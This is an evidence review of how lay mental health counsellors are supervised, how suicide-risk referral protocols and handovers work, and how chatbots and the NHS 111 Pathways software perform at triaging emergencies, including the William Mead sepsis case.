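Once counsellors are at work, reviewers can use recordings to judge how closely they follow the manual and how well they counsel. In the Goa programme's weekly groups, lay therapists listened to a whole session, 43 minutes on average, and rated it independently before discussing it with the therapist who gave it. Experts led the groups at first, and later the therapists took turns. Singla and colleagues compared peers' and experts' ratings of 189 sessions of depression or alcohol counselling over three stages.

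Peers rated the skills specific to the depression treatment slightly more generously than experts did. On a scale from 0 to 4, they gave 0.24 points more in the first stage and 0.30 more in the second. By the third stage the gap was 0.12 and no longer statistically significant. The expert ratings were also an imperfect standard, since two experts who rated the same depression session blind agreed only moderately, at about 0.6 where 1 would be perfect.

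Peers' scores varied less than experts' scores. In the third stage, experts' scores for general counselling skills ranged from 1.60 to 4.00, and peers' scores from 2.08 to 3.40. Averaging the marks of several peers probably explains some of the difference, because it pulls extreme scores towards the middle. The raters also knew whose session they were hearing, which makes it harder to give a colleague a very low mark. A manager who saw only the peers' scores would have had less warning about the worst session.

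Recording also has practical limits. Researchers planning trials of a volunteer-delivered version of the Thinking Healthy Programme intended to record every session in India and have experts rate 5% of them. They dropped recording in Pakistan because women there did not accept it, according to *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of the peer-delivered Thinking Healthy Programme*.

Peer supervision has since spread to larger groups. *Scaling up the task-sharing of psychological therapies* describes PEERS, a smartphone application with which Indian treatment providers rate one another's sessions and track patients' progress. By publication, 215 providers had trained to use it. Here too, tools for monitoring quality were added before tools for detecting danger, and the changes providers suggested included a prompt to assess suicide risk.

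In a pilot in Kerala, India, two experienced lay workers each supervised six less experienced colleagues, who had at least 12 one-hour individual sessions over six months. *Design and Evaluation of Peer Supervision for Community Mental Health Workers* (Pallikkuth, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) reports that interviewees said the supervision had improved the workers' performance and supported them emotionally. The pilot had no comparison group or patient data, so it shows mainly that workers liked the arrangement.

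The two supervisors were peers only in a loose sense, since they had six years of supervised fieldwork and three years of training in supervision with a senior clinical psychologist. A programme that starts with no specialists could not produce such peers. They also observed a colleague's work only when the colleague felt stuck. This helps workers who know that something is wrong, but the dangerous problems are often the ones a worker hasn't noticed. Hill, Dumbaugh and colleagues (2014), in *Supervising community health workers in low-income countries*, also raise the concern that peers may fail to recognise weaknesses they share.

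### Studies that vary supervision

The largest body of evidence comes from *Effectiveness of strategies to improve health-care provider practices* (Rowe, Rowe and colleagues, 2018), which covers 337 studies from low- and middle-income countries. Its main measure was the change in good practice, such as the percentage of patients who received the correct treatment. The table gives the median improvement over comparison groups that got nothing new.

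| What the programme added | Comparisons | Median improvement, percentage points | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed information, for professionals | 8 | 1.4 | Moderate |
| Training, for professionals | 78 | 10.3 | Low |
| Supervision, for professionals | 16 | 14.8 | Moderate |
| Supervision and training, for professionals | 26 | 18.0 | Very low |
| Group problem solving, for professionals | 12 | 28.0 | Low |
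| Training, for lay workers | 4 | 2.4 | Low |

Each row comes from a different set of studies, which limits comparisons between them. In these figures, supervision has a larger effect than training, and the two together have a larger effect than either alone. When Rowe and colleagues used a single model to estimate what each component added to a programme, supervision added only 1.0 point (−1.8 to 3.9), compared with 6.4 for training and 13.6 for group problem solving. They also found signs of publication bias among the studies that combined supervision with training, so some disappointing results may never have been published.

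The 2018 review counted audits and peer review as supervision. Rowe, Ross-Degnan and colleagues (2022) separated these from routine supervision in an analysis of 81 studies, *The effectiveness of supervision strategies to improve health care provider practices*. Routine supervision by itself improved professionals' practice by a median of 10.7 percentage points in nine comparisons. When programmes added it to other measures, such as training, the gain was 4.1 points in four comparisons. These gains are useful but leave a lot of bad care. If workers treat 40% of patients correctly, a 10.7-point gain still leaves almost half of patients with the wrong treatment.

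The effect of supervision was 8.8 to 11.5 points larger when supervisors were themselves supervised, and 14.2 to 20.8 points larger when they solved problems with workers. Standard checklists and training for supervisors had no clear effect. These findings are tentative because the team tested many features on mostly weak studies and used a looser threshold for statistical significance than usual. They fit the apprenticeship model, which includes both supervision of supervisors and joint problem solving.

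Rowe and colleagues found only four eligible studies of supervision of lay workers, and the results varied too much to summarise. In one direct comparison, monthly supervision did better than two-monthly supervision by 7.5 points.

A later trial, the most direct test with lay workers, had a disappointing result. In *The effect of supervision on community health workers' effectiveness with households*, Rotheram-Borus, le Roux and colleagues (2023) randomised eight rural clinics in South Africa, whose 43 community health workers visited pregnant women and new mothers at home. All the workers had a month of extra training, and trainers accompanied them on early visits. Four clinics then kept the government's supervision, in which nobody went into the field or verified that visits took place. At the other four, experienced supervisors from a charity dropped in on home visits every two weeks,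 checked the workers' records and gave feedback.

Rotheram-Borus and colleagues followed 815 mothers for two years after they gave birth. Of 13 outcomes, including breastfeeding, malnutrition, immunisation and depression, only adherence to HIV medication was significantly better with closer supervision. They concluded that supervision and monitoring were not enough to improve the workers' impact.

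That conclusion is a little too strong for a trial with eight clinics, which could have detected only large effects. Eleven of the 13 outcomes leaned towards the better supervised clinics. However, those clinics' workers also had backpacks with scales, thermometers and vitamin A, and their supervisors had transport for medical emergencies. Both should have widened the difference. A gap this small would be surprising if close supervision were the main reason home visits help families.

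### Supervision in ordinary services

Rotheram-Borus and colleagues asked for records of which homes the workers had visited but could not get them. The government supervision in that trial was not unusual. *The effect of a roving nurse mentor on household coverage* (Goudge, Babalola and colleagues, 2023) names inadequate supervision as one reason that many community health worker programmes struggle. Hill and colleagues report that routine supervision in many countries often reaches few workers and is irregular, unsupportive and demotivating. In a Ghanaian study they cite, only 15% of health workers felt supported by their supervisor.

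In a Brazilian trial, supervisors visiting family planning distributors spent an average of 59 minutes collecting statistics and 6 minutes discussing the distributor's performance. When the programme cut visits from monthly to quarterly, there was no measurable loss of new clients, return visits or staff. This could mean that the programme needed little supervision, or that it had hardly any to begin with. The second explanation seems more likely, because in a Benin trial of fuller supervision, with more support for workers, the share of children who received the recommended care was 27 percentage points higher than in areas with routine supervision. The Benin comparison was no longer properly randomised by the end, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

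Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing health professional clinical performance through supervision strategies*, studied ordinary services on a much larger scale, using survey data from 5,311 facilities in eight countries where observers had scored doctors and nurses on 20 steps in the care of sick children. Staff who had received any supervision in the past six months scored 0.10 points higher out of 20, which was not statistically significant. Supervision with feedback was associated with scores 0.17 points higher, and supervision with training with scores 0.51 points higher. Supervision alone was associated with better care only in facilities that also had systems such as regular quality assurance, where the difference was 0.29 points. Better managed clinics may do all of these things and also give better care for other reasons, so even these small differences may overstate the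 effect of supervision.

Supervision also varies across mental health programmes. Kasujja and colleagues found 18 studies of lay mental health workers in East Africa, with supervision ranging from daily contact to none reported. In Somaliland, psychologists supervised the leaders of trauma groups through weekly WhatsApp text messages, so they could respond only to what the leaders chose to write. Few of the 18 studies tested whether their supervision worked.

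Cost explains part of the gap between trials and ordinary services. Rowe and colleagues put the median cost of a supervision visit at $46 per professional worker in 2022, based on only five studies. At that price, monthly visits would cost about $550 a year for each worker. The number of supervisors is also a constraint. A Kenyan trauma therapy programme had seven supervisors for 150 lay counsellors, and *Applying human-centered design to maximize acceptability, feasibility, and usability of mobile technology* describes their face-to-face meetings as costly and slow.

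Some programmes seem to manage with less supervision. The Lady Health Workers in the original Thinking Healthy trial had only monthly group supervision and still achieved one of the largest effects on depression. But new counsellors who do not know their patients may need much more.

### Quality and safety

These studies suggest that supervision can improve the quality of health workers' care, especially when it includes feedback and joint problem solving, but that much of what services call supervision probably achieves little. The evidence is better for professionals than for lay workers.

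The studies provide much less evidence about safety, which depends on the few patients for whom something goes badly wrong. A counsellor can follow the manual well in 99 sessions and miss a suicide plan in the hundredth, and her average rating would barely change.

Reviewing only a sample of sessions makes a single mistake hard to find. If reviewers listen to a random 10% of sessions, as in HAP, and a counsellor changes the subject in ten sessions when patients mention death, the chance that the sample includes at least one of those sessions is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If she does it once, the chance is 10%. With a 5% sample, these figures fall to 40% and 5%. Case review can therefore find bad habits reasonably well, but it will usually miss single errors. In either case, the reviewer hears the session after the patient has gone home.

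Scope limits, symptom questionnaires and a supervisor who answers the phone can all take effect sooner. It is reasonable to expect these safeguards to prevent harm, but neither the two reviews by Rowe and colleagues nor the South African trial isolated their effect on serious harm. The trials of lay therapy could not isolate it either, because they kept the safeguards in place and were too small to measure rare events.

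The therapy trials do not prove that supervision prevented deaths. But their limited safety evidence comes from supervised care, so a service that removes the supervisors needs new evidence that its patients are safe.

Researchers could get some of that evidence without thousands of patients. With counsellors' prior consent, they could send actors posing as patients who mention suicidal thoughts in passing. If supervised counsellors missed the remark in 20% of visits and unsupervised ones in 40%, a trial would need about 80 visits per group to detect the difference, using the same formula that gave 1,900 patients per group for suicide attempts. It would need somewhat more if each counsellor received several visits.

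## How dangerous cases are passed to someone more qualified

Case review comes too late for a patient in immediate danger, so services need a separate procedure for emergencies. The worker recognises a danger sign, contacts a named person and hands over the patient, and someone then confirms that the patient arrived. The therapy trials provide little information on how often each step works, but several teams have published their protocols, and other researchers have counted how many referred patients reached a clinic.

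### From a danger sign to a named person

Lay counsellors in northern Thailand followed a protocol that left them few decisions to make alone. *A suicide safety protocol with vulnerable populations with chronic physical health conditions* (Sardana, Oo and colleagues, 2026) describes its use with adults displaced from Myanmar who had diabetes or high blood pressure. At every session, the counsellor asked whether the client had had thoughts of suicide since the previous session. If so, the counsellor asked four more questions to establish the level of risk. Thoughts alone counted as low risk, thoughts with a plan or method as medium risk, and thoughts with a plan and the means to carry it out as high risk.

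Counsellors contacted the supervisor at the end of the session if the client was at low risk, but called at once, with the client still there, if the risk was medium or high. Counsellors who were unsure of the risk level also had to call the supervisor into the session. This rule is sensible because a nervous beginner might otherwise settle on the lower level.

Every client with suicidal thoughts also got a safety plan, which took 20 to 30 minutes to draw up. It could include warning signs, ways of coping, a promise to stay safe for the next 24 hours, and a relative or friend who would keep watch during that time. The counsellor recorded the risk level within 24 hours, and the supervisor reviewed the record.

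Of the 224 adults who joined the study, 13 reported suicidal thoughts at intake. Nine were at low risk, two at medium and two at high. One woman was at low risk at intake but told her counsellor about a suicide plan at her first session, a change that a service would have missed if it asked about suicidal thoughts only at intake.

A worker on the phone can't stay with a patient until help comes. In *Assessing suicidality during the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic*, Landrum, Akiba and colleagues (2023) adapted a protocol for phone interviews in Malawi, conducted by research assistants with at least a secondary education. If a patient reported thoughts of death or self-harm on the last PHQ-9 question, the assistant assessed the risk, then confirmed where the patient was and whether anyone nearby could help. At the highest risk levels, the assistant asked the patient to go to the nearest health facility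 with a trusted person. If no trusted person was available, the assistant tried the patient's emergency contact, then a health professional at the facility.

The Friendship Bench set a simpler "red flag" rule when it prepared to expand to 60 clinics, according to *Scaling up interventions for depression in sub-Saharan Africa* (Chibanda, Verhey and colleagues, 2016). The table compares the three protocols.

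| Protocol and threshold | Who gets involved, and when | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Thailand, low risk | Supervisor, at the end of the session | Safety plan; the same questions at every session |
| Thailand, medium or high risk | Supervisor, immediately, with the client present | Safety plan and daily checks |
| Malawi, passive or low risk | The patient agrees to tell a trusted person if things get worse | Weekly calls |
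| Malawi, moderate risk | As for low risk | Calls every three days |
| Malawi, high or emergency risk | A trusted person nearby, an emergency contact or the health facility, during the call | Daily calls |
| Friendship Bench, 11 or more out of 14 on the symptom scale, or "yes" to suicidal thoughts | Supervisor, or a team of a doctor, a nurse and a psychologist, immediately | Depression questionnaire, then treatment at the clinic or specialist advice |

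The Friendship Bench threshold is low enough to produce many referrals. Comparison patients in its trial started only just below the threshold on average, so a large share of ordinary patients probably meet it. *'Opening up the mind'* reports that in 2013, before the expansion, lay workers asked the supervisor for advice or an assessment after 228 of 656 visits but referred only four patients to the psychiatrist. Supervisors were handling nearly all the difficult cases. If software replaced the supervisors, either the psychiatrist would get far more calls or the software would have to decide which cases to pass on.

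Who takes over a dangerous case varies widely between programmes. Murray and colleagues describe an earlier project on the Thai border in which one of the four local supervisors was a physician who took emergencies. In an Indonesian online programme, *Guided Act and Feel Indonesia (GAF-ID)*, each clinical psychologist was to supervise three to five lay counsellors and speak to participants only in a suicidal crisis or another serious deterioration. *Principles for delivery of youth lay counsellor programs* describes a pilot in Botswana where someone on site, trained in mental health first aid, could pass complex cases to a professional on a rota.

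In the Thai study, specialists were so scarce that counsellors and supervisors did most of the follow-up themselves, although one high-risk woman saw a psychiatrist. The more qualified person may therefore be a lay worker with more experience, who can give the counsellor a second opinion but can't provide a diagnosis, a prescription or a hospital bed.

These protocols also don't predict suicide well. Sardana and colleagues acknowledge that researchers dispute the value of sorting people into risk levels, and they defend their protocol as a way to organise decisions, supervision and referral. That defence is fair, because a counsellor who knows whom to ring doesn't need to predict suicide. But people still have to follow the protocol, and in Malawi staff had to remind the assistant to use the new one in the first case.

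### Whether referred patients arrive

Landrum and colleagues followed all 15 patients who needed a risk assessment until they no longer reported suicidal thoughts, which took an average of 2.4 contacts over two weeks. A coordinator and a psychiatrist reviewed the cases every week, and the team closed a case only when it agreed that the assistant had completed every step and the risk had passed. There were no suicide attempts or deaths. The study shows that close follow-up by phone is workable, but it doesn't show that follow-up prevents suicide, because 11 of the 15 patients had only passive thoughts of suicide and there was no comparison group.

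The assistants had more trouble after making a referral. Some patients had no phone credit to call back. Others would have had to pay for a long journey to a district hospital because the nearest facility had no mental health care. Poor service there sometimes damaged patients' trust in the assistant who had referred them.

Most of the figures on whether referred patients reach care come from child health. *Completion of community health worker initiated patient referrals* (Jarolimova, Baguma and colleagues, 2018) tracked children in western Uganda whom community health workers had referred to a health centre. The workers reported each referral by text message, a researcher looked for the child in the centre's registers, and the family was visited again two to three weeks later. Of 136 children, 89% got further care somewhere and 75% went to the centre they had been referred to. Of those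 visits, 90% were confirmed in the registers.

Of the children referred at weekends, 58% reached the centre, compared with 79% on weekdays. Some families expected the centre to be closed or short of medicine. Children who went were no more likely to have improved than those who didn't, perhaps because families kept the less sick ones at home, or because the centre did little for those who went.

In other programmes, the share of referred patients who reach a facility varies widely. *A systematic review of community-to-facility neonatal referral completion rates* found that between 34% and 97% of newborns referred with danger signs arrived, with a median of 74%. *Community Health Workers and Stand-Alone or Integrated Case Management of Malaria* found a median of 67%. It also found that workers in three studies correctly referred between 29% and 70% of severe cases.

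Missed and uncompleted referrals add up. Community health workers in southwestern Uganda referred 78% of 229 children with a recorded danger sign, according to *Management of children with danger signs in integrated community case management care*. If 75% of those referred reached the health centre they were referred to, as in Jarolimova and colleagues' study, about 58% of children with a recorded danger sign would get there. The figure would be lower still if it included children whose danger signs nobody recorded.

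Adults referred for mental health problems may be less likely to show up than sick children. *Leveraging behavioral economics and implementation science to engage patients at risk* reports that only half of patients referred from primary care attend a first mental health visit. A mother can see that her baby has a fever, but a depressed person may doubt that the trip is worth making.

Patients who don't arrive may also be those in the most danger. *Trends in Primary Mental Health Care Service Use and Subsequent Self-Harm* reports that, in western Sydney, people at risk of suicide who later came to hospital after harming themselves were more likely to have missed care after a referral or to have had fewer sessions. A missed appointment is therefore a reason to look for the patient, although the finding doesn't prove that attending would have protected these people, since the most distressed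 may also find it hardest to attend. In Thailand, when clients missed a clinic visit or did not answer the phone, staff went to their homes.

### How many alerts a service has to review

Software can ask about suicide in every conversation, which would help identify people at risk. A person must then review each alert, and the amount of work depends on how common acute risk is and how accurate the screening is.

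Suppose an online counselling service has 1,000 clients a week, 20 of them at acute risk. That 2% is close to the proportion at medium or high risk in the Thai study, which was 4 of 224. The screening has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the people at acute risk. Its specificity is 95%, so it correctly leaves 95% of the others alone. For N clients, of whom a proportion p are at risk, the number of alerts is

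alerts = N × [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

The screening finds 18 of the 20 people at risk and misses 2. It also wrongly flags 49 of the other 980 (5%). If a reviewer spends 20 minutes on each of the 67 alerts, the work takes about 22 hours a week. Although the screening sounds very accurate, nearly three quarters of that time goes to people who are not at acute risk.

One part-time reviewer could handle this. A company with 100,000 clients a week would need a department, as the second column of figures shows. The last column shows the same company's figures if it raises the sensitivity of its screening to 95% and specificity falls to 85%.

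| | 1,000 clients | 100,000 clients | 100,000 clients, more sensitive screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| At acute risk | 20 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Found | 18 | 1,800 | 1,900 |
| Missed | 2 | 200 | 100 |
| False alarms | 49 | 4,900 | 14,700 |
| Hours of review a week | 22 | 2,233 | 5,533 |
| Full-time reviewers (40 hours) | 0.6 | 56 | 138 |

Finding 100 more people at risk each week takes 82 more reviewers. A company under pressure to cut costs therefore has a reason to make the screening less sensitive. Everyone would notice that reviewers were seeing fewer false alarms, but the additional at-risk clients it missed would not appear in the alert figures.

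The estimate of 56 reviewers is low because it is based on reviewers spending every working hour on alerts and does not cover nights and weekends, when someone also has to be on duty. Twenty minutes may be enough to dismiss a false alarm, but in Thailand the safety plan alone took at least that long, and the patients in Malawi needed further calls.

The share of people at risk is also far higher in some groups. In a pilot study of 55 young refugees in a trauma programme, 48% had suicidal thoughts or plans, according to *Readiness of Allied Professionals to Join the Mental Health Workforce*. The programme's lay counsellors ask structured questions about suicide but leave the full risk assessment to specialist services. If the screening in the example were used to detect such thoughts in a similar group, it would flag about 458 of every 1,000 clients.

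Even a perfect review doesn't ensure that clients get care. If half of the 18 people the screening finds attend their first appointment, which is the figure for primary care referrals, only 9 of the original 20 see someone more qualified.

### How well chatbots recognise emergencies

Many people now describe their symptoms to a general chatbot that is not part of any clinic. The chatbot's answer acts as triage, a judgement of how urgently the person needs care. The most dangerous error is under-triage, judging a problem to be less urgent than it is.

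OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it within days of the launch on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had played down the symptoms. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-5-mini with extended reasoning, had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

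That figure comes from only four cases covering two conditions. A worsening asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, accounted for the other five. The chatbot missed no emergencies in 128 responses to a separate set of textbook cases, such as stroke and severe allergic reactions.

The result also depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 cases to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the four emergency cases, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original wording and answer format. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words, the rate was 50% if the models could answer freely and 21% if they had to choose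 one letter.

The free answers scored badly partly because no category on the scale fit them well. A typical reply to the ketoacidosis case without test results was to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or impossible to get. The scoring recorded this as "within 24 to 48 hours". Across all the free answers, 60% gave advice that depended on information the model did not have. A doctor who checked a sample of the answers also disagreed with the original researchers' judgment that the asthma case needed an emergency department.

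So 52% is not a good estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. But conditional advice leaves the final decision to a sick person. A nurse who gave the same advice could ring back an hour later to ask about the reading.

The largest psychiatric test had better results. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 cases written with help from GPT-5.4 and checked by a consultant psychiatrist. Each chatbot received one message per case and chose among routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24 to 48 hours, and immediate assessment. The chatbots rated 23 of 415 emergencies as less urgent than they were, or 5.5% (1.8 to 15.9). The rate was 8.1% in cases that at least 75% of clinicians rated as emergencies.

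In all 23 errors, the chatbot recommended assessment within 24 to 48 hours. It had often recognised that the person was getting much worse, but treated the case as less urgent because there was no active suicidal intent or violence. All 23 also came with a high confidence rating, so a service could not have caught them by sending only the chatbot's uncertain cases to a person.

In 763 of their 786 errors, the chatbots overstated how urgently the person needed care. They sent nearly half of the people who needed assessment within 24 to 48 hours to immediate care instead. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to overstate urgency more in other cases. If each of these answers went to a human reviewer, the false alarms would soon take up all of the reviewer's time.

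The test was easy in one important way because each message, at about 560 words, contained every fact needed to judge the urgency. Mrs Banda gave only an indirect hint. A chatbot would have had to notice it and ask about it, and Weilnhammer and colleagues did not test either skill.

Newer models were not reliably better at spotting emergencies in this test. In four pairs of older and newer models from the same families, the proportion of emergencies recognised changed by +7.1, +4.2, 0.0 and −3.6 percentage points. Each chatbot had at most 28 emergency cases, so each change amounts to at most two cases. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the newest models in both this test and Fraile Navarro and colleagues' study, but newer models have since replaced them. The replacements' error rates may be different, and are not necessarily lower.

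### Signposting and handover

When ChatGPT Health detects a crisis, it can show a "Help is available" banner with a link to the American 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. This is signposting, which tells the user where to find help but doesn't alert anyone else that the user needs it. In a handover, a particular person finds out who the patient is, takes responsibility for them, and will notice if they don't arrive. The protocols in Thailand and Malawi were designed for handover.

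Even the banner directing people to help was unreliable. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on 14 cases of people with suicidal thoughts, in 16 versions each, and it appeared for only four of the cases. One patient described weeks of suicidal thoughts and had considered a specific method. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only his symptoms, and in none when it also included normal blood tests. The chatbot's written answers recommended urgent care in both sets, so a test of those answers alone would have missed the fault.

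Correct advice often has little effect if nobody follows it up. In one study covered by the review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, 53% of the patients whose cases the software rated as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have gone elsewhere or recovered. If the service only advises patients where to go, it cannot distinguish these patients from those who stayed at home and got worse.

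Health workers can catch some of the mistakes made by a service's software. In a 2025 comparison, *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini sent all five emergency cases to the emergency department. The online symptom checker of NHS 111, the British urgent care service, missed a sudden and dangerous rise in eye pressure. But it recommended a call with a nurse, who might still have caught the problem. Five cases are too few to rank the systems.

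Software can also start a handover. In the plan for a school trial, *Trial for the Prevention of Depression (TriPoD) in final-year secondary students*, a student who reports serious suicidal thoughts sees a message encouraging them to seek support. The software also alerts a researcher, who gives the student's name to the school counsellor, and the counsellor contacts the student. In a Danish trial, *Youth Aware of Mental Health for Danish School Adolescents*, an expert in suicide risk reviews each worrying answer, the team telephones the student, and if the danger is imminent a family member goes with the student to the emergency department. At the American company Grow Therapy, alerts go to the patient's therapist.

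Schools already know who their students are, which makes handover much easier. A chatbot company may not know a user's real name or location, and some people may confide in a chatbot because it won't tell anyone. Asking permission is one way around this. In *The World Mental Health International College Student Survey in Canada*, students who say they are likely to act on a suicide plan get a list of services and a request for consent to contact the university's counselling service for them. A chatbot could make the same offer, but only if a service had agreed to take the referral and had someone free to ring the user back.

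## NHS 111: nurses replaced by call handlers following software

England moved most of its telephone triage from nurses to software when NHS 111 replaced NHS Direct, a national advice line run mainly by nurses that closed in March 2014. NHS 111 takes calls about urgent problems that aren't obviously life-threatening. Call handlers with no clinical qualification answer the phone and read questions from a program called NHS Pathways, which also determines where the caller should go. They can pass a call to a nurse, paramedic or doctor.

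NHS Direct's nurses also used algorithms. In a Commons debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 26th January 2016* (2016), Gisela Stuart, the minister who set up NHS Direct, recalled that a meningitis case was one of the first to prompt a review of them. Under NHS 111, call handlers applied the algorithms instead. A nurse may notice that a result makes no clinical sense, but a handler has to trust it or ask someone else. In the same debate, Philippa Whitford, an MP and doctor, said that NHS Direct's nurses had at first worked in local out-of-hours GP centres, where a nurse who was unsure could hand the phone to a doctor.

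### How NHS Pathways works

NHS Pathways is rule-based software, not modern AI. People wrote every question and every branch, and the same answers always lead to the same result. The program doesn't analyse the caller's speech or learn from past calls. Its record doesn't show how well a language model would do the same job, but a service using one would need much the same safeguards.

The handler chooses the pathway that fits the main complaint and reads out the first question, and each answer determines the next one. Questions about immediate threats to life come first, so a caller with a dangerous symptom gets an ambulance without answering the rest. The program rules out serious causes, without making a diagnosis, until it reaches a "disposition", which is a type of care and often a deadline, such as speaking to a clinician within two hours. A linked directory then lists suitable local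 services.

In a letter to a coroner, NHS England (2026) described the pathway for vomiting. The first questions cover unconsciousness, shock and severe breathlessness, any of which leads to an ambulance. The next questions cover confusion, vomiting blood and repeated vomiting. Call handlers also ask about surgery in the past seven days, unless the caller's earlier answers have already produced an outcome.

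Handlers train with practice scenarios and a mentor before they take live calls, and they train again with each new release of the software, about every 12 weeks. Their employers audit calls every month. Handlers learn to probe vague answers and to treat a call as "complex" if it involves medicines, medical procedures or anything at the limit of their knowledge. The training motto is "If in doubt, shout". The software licence requires a clinician to be immediately available to handlers at all hours. In the 2016 debate, the opposition's health spokeswoman said handlers received "as little as six weeks" of training, which is not an official figure.

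### The pilots and the national service

The government first tried NHS 111 in four areas: Durham and Darlington, Nottingham, Lincolnshire and Luton. *Evaluation of NHS 111 pilot sites* (Turner, O'Cathain and colleagues, 2012) compared them with three areas that did not have the new line, using monthly figures for the two years before the launch and the year after it. An ambulance service ran the Durham and Darlington line, and NHS Direct ran the other three, with its own nurses as backup.

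Across the four NHS 111 pilot sites, emergency ambulance calls, emergency department visits and use of urgent care did not change significantly. For every 1,000 calls that NHS 111 triaged, NHS Direct received 193 fewer calls, but ambulances attended 29 more incidents. The pilots cost the NHS an estimated extra £307,000 a month, with a range from a saving of £118,000 to a cost of £733,000. Of the callers who returned a survey, 73% were very satisfied.

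The evaluation provided little evidence about safety. None of its seven main methods counted deaths or missed emergencies among callers. Five clinicians reviewed 54 calls and mostly agreed with the outcomes, even though the researchers had deliberately included calls that seemed to have gone wrong. But a sample of 54 from more than 353,000 calls was too small to show how often rare errors occurred.

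Turner and colleagues could not rely on earlier research, because almost all of it concerned triage by nurses and doctors. At least one randomised trial supported the earlier move from doctors to nurses. In that trial, nurses dealt with half of out-of-hours calls without referring them to a GP. The team found no previous studies of call handlers using software.

*Has the NHS 111 urgent care telephone service been a success?* (Pope, Turnbull and colleagues, 2017) followed the service as it spread. The team spent 356 hours observing five providers between 2011 and 2013 and held focus groups with 47 staff. Often only one or two clinicians were on shift. The team then analysed national figures up to July 2016 on how often clinicians became involved.

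| Share of answered calls | February–March 2014 | July 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed to a clinician | 20.2% | 19.6% |
| Put through during the call | 11.8% | 7.0% |
| Called back later | 8.4% | 12.6% |
| Called back within 10 minutes | 4.0% | 4.8% |

The overall share hardly changed, but callers waited longer. Handlers put 58% of callers who needed a clinician straight through in early 2014, but only 36% by July 2016. The share of all answered calls in which the caller waited more than ten minutes for a call back rose from 4.4% to 7.8%, or about 89,000 people in July 2016.

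In the pilots, call backs made up less than 2% of answered calls. If providers counted call backs the same way throughout, clinicians were much more readily available in the pilots that Turner and colleagues evaluated than in the national service that followed.

Pope and colleagues found no good data on whether the new service had improved patients' health or saved money. Handlers earn less than nurses, but a service may need so many more of them that the saving disappears.

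### William Mead

William Mead, from Penryn in Cornwall, died of sepsis on 14 December 2014, aged 12 months. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can damage the organs, and William's followed a long-standing chest infection. His mother, Melissa Mead, had spoken to medical staff at least nine times in the previous 11 weeks, according to Healthcare Leader. The day before he died, she rang NHS 111 and also spoke to an out-of-hours GP.

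NHS England published its inquiry in January 2016. Pulse's *NHS 111 ‘not sensitive enough’ to pick up potentially fatal conditions* quotes the inquiry's finding that NHS Pathways had "limited sensitivity to red flags relating to sepsis", such as a sudden drop in temperature. The structured questions were particularly poor at detecting small changes in a child who was getting worse.

The inquiry also found that the handler should have treated the call as complex because of William's symptoms and recent medical history, and should have asked more questions and asked a clinician for help. The service relied on handlers to recognise when the script was not enough, but Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary, told Parliament that they were "trained not to deviate from their script".

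Other services had failed William too. His GPs had not recorded everything relevant or considered his many visits together, and his mother got only vague advice about signs that he was getting worse. The inquiry panel thought pressure to prescribe fewer antibiotics and send fewer patients to hospital might have influenced the GPs. The out-of-hours doctor could not see William's records, and William did not have all the classic signs of sepsis. According to BBC News' *NHS 111 'missed chances to save sepsis baby William Mead'*, the inquiry concluded that he would probably have survived if any of several missed opportunities had been taken.

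It concluded that a doctor or nurse taking the 111 call would probably have recognised his crying as that of a child in distress. NHS Pathways could not take the crying into account because it uses only the answers the handler enters. This conclusion is plausible, but a doctor who spoke to the family that night decided that William could wait until morning because he was sleeping peacefully. A clinician on the 111 line might have saved William, but his case also shows that clinicians can miss sepsis over the phone.

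Every NHS 111 call centre in England used the same questions, so the fault and its correction both applied nationwide. NHS England's *Response to the Recommendations in the William Mead Root Cause Analysis* (2016) sets out the new rules. If a baby under one was cold or clammy, the software had to recommend, at a minimum, going to an emergency department within an hour. NHS England also added a question about cold hands and feet in severely ill young children, and told handlers to pass more types of calls to clinicians. The software changes began going live in May 2016, 17 months after William's death.

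Children still died of sepsis after calls to these services. Theo Tuikubulau, aged three, died in July 2022 after his mother called 999 and 111 several times. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Theo Tuikubulau Prevention of Future Deaths Report* (2026) records the coroner's concern that a patient with breathing problems may get a different ambulance response depending on whether the call centre uses NHS Pathways or another triage system.

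### The Covid-19 Response Service

In March 2020 the NHS opened a separate line for people with Covid-19 symptoms, the Covid-19 Response Service, with far weaker safeguards. HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, examined it in *NHS 111’s response to callers with Covid-19-related symptoms during the pandemic*. The NHS set up the service in under a week, using dormant contracts for an influenza pandemic, and private companies recruited nearly 6,000 handlers. Instead of NHS Pathways, the handlers used a short coronavirus questionnaire, at first on paper, and told callers that they needed no help for now, needed further assessment or should stay at home.

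The questionnaire never included a question about other illnesses, even after official documents confirmed in March 2020 that diabetes made severe Covid-19 more likely. Callers reached a clinician only if they said illness had stopped all their usual daily activities. A person with diabetes who was getting steadily worse but could still do some of those activities would not have qualified.

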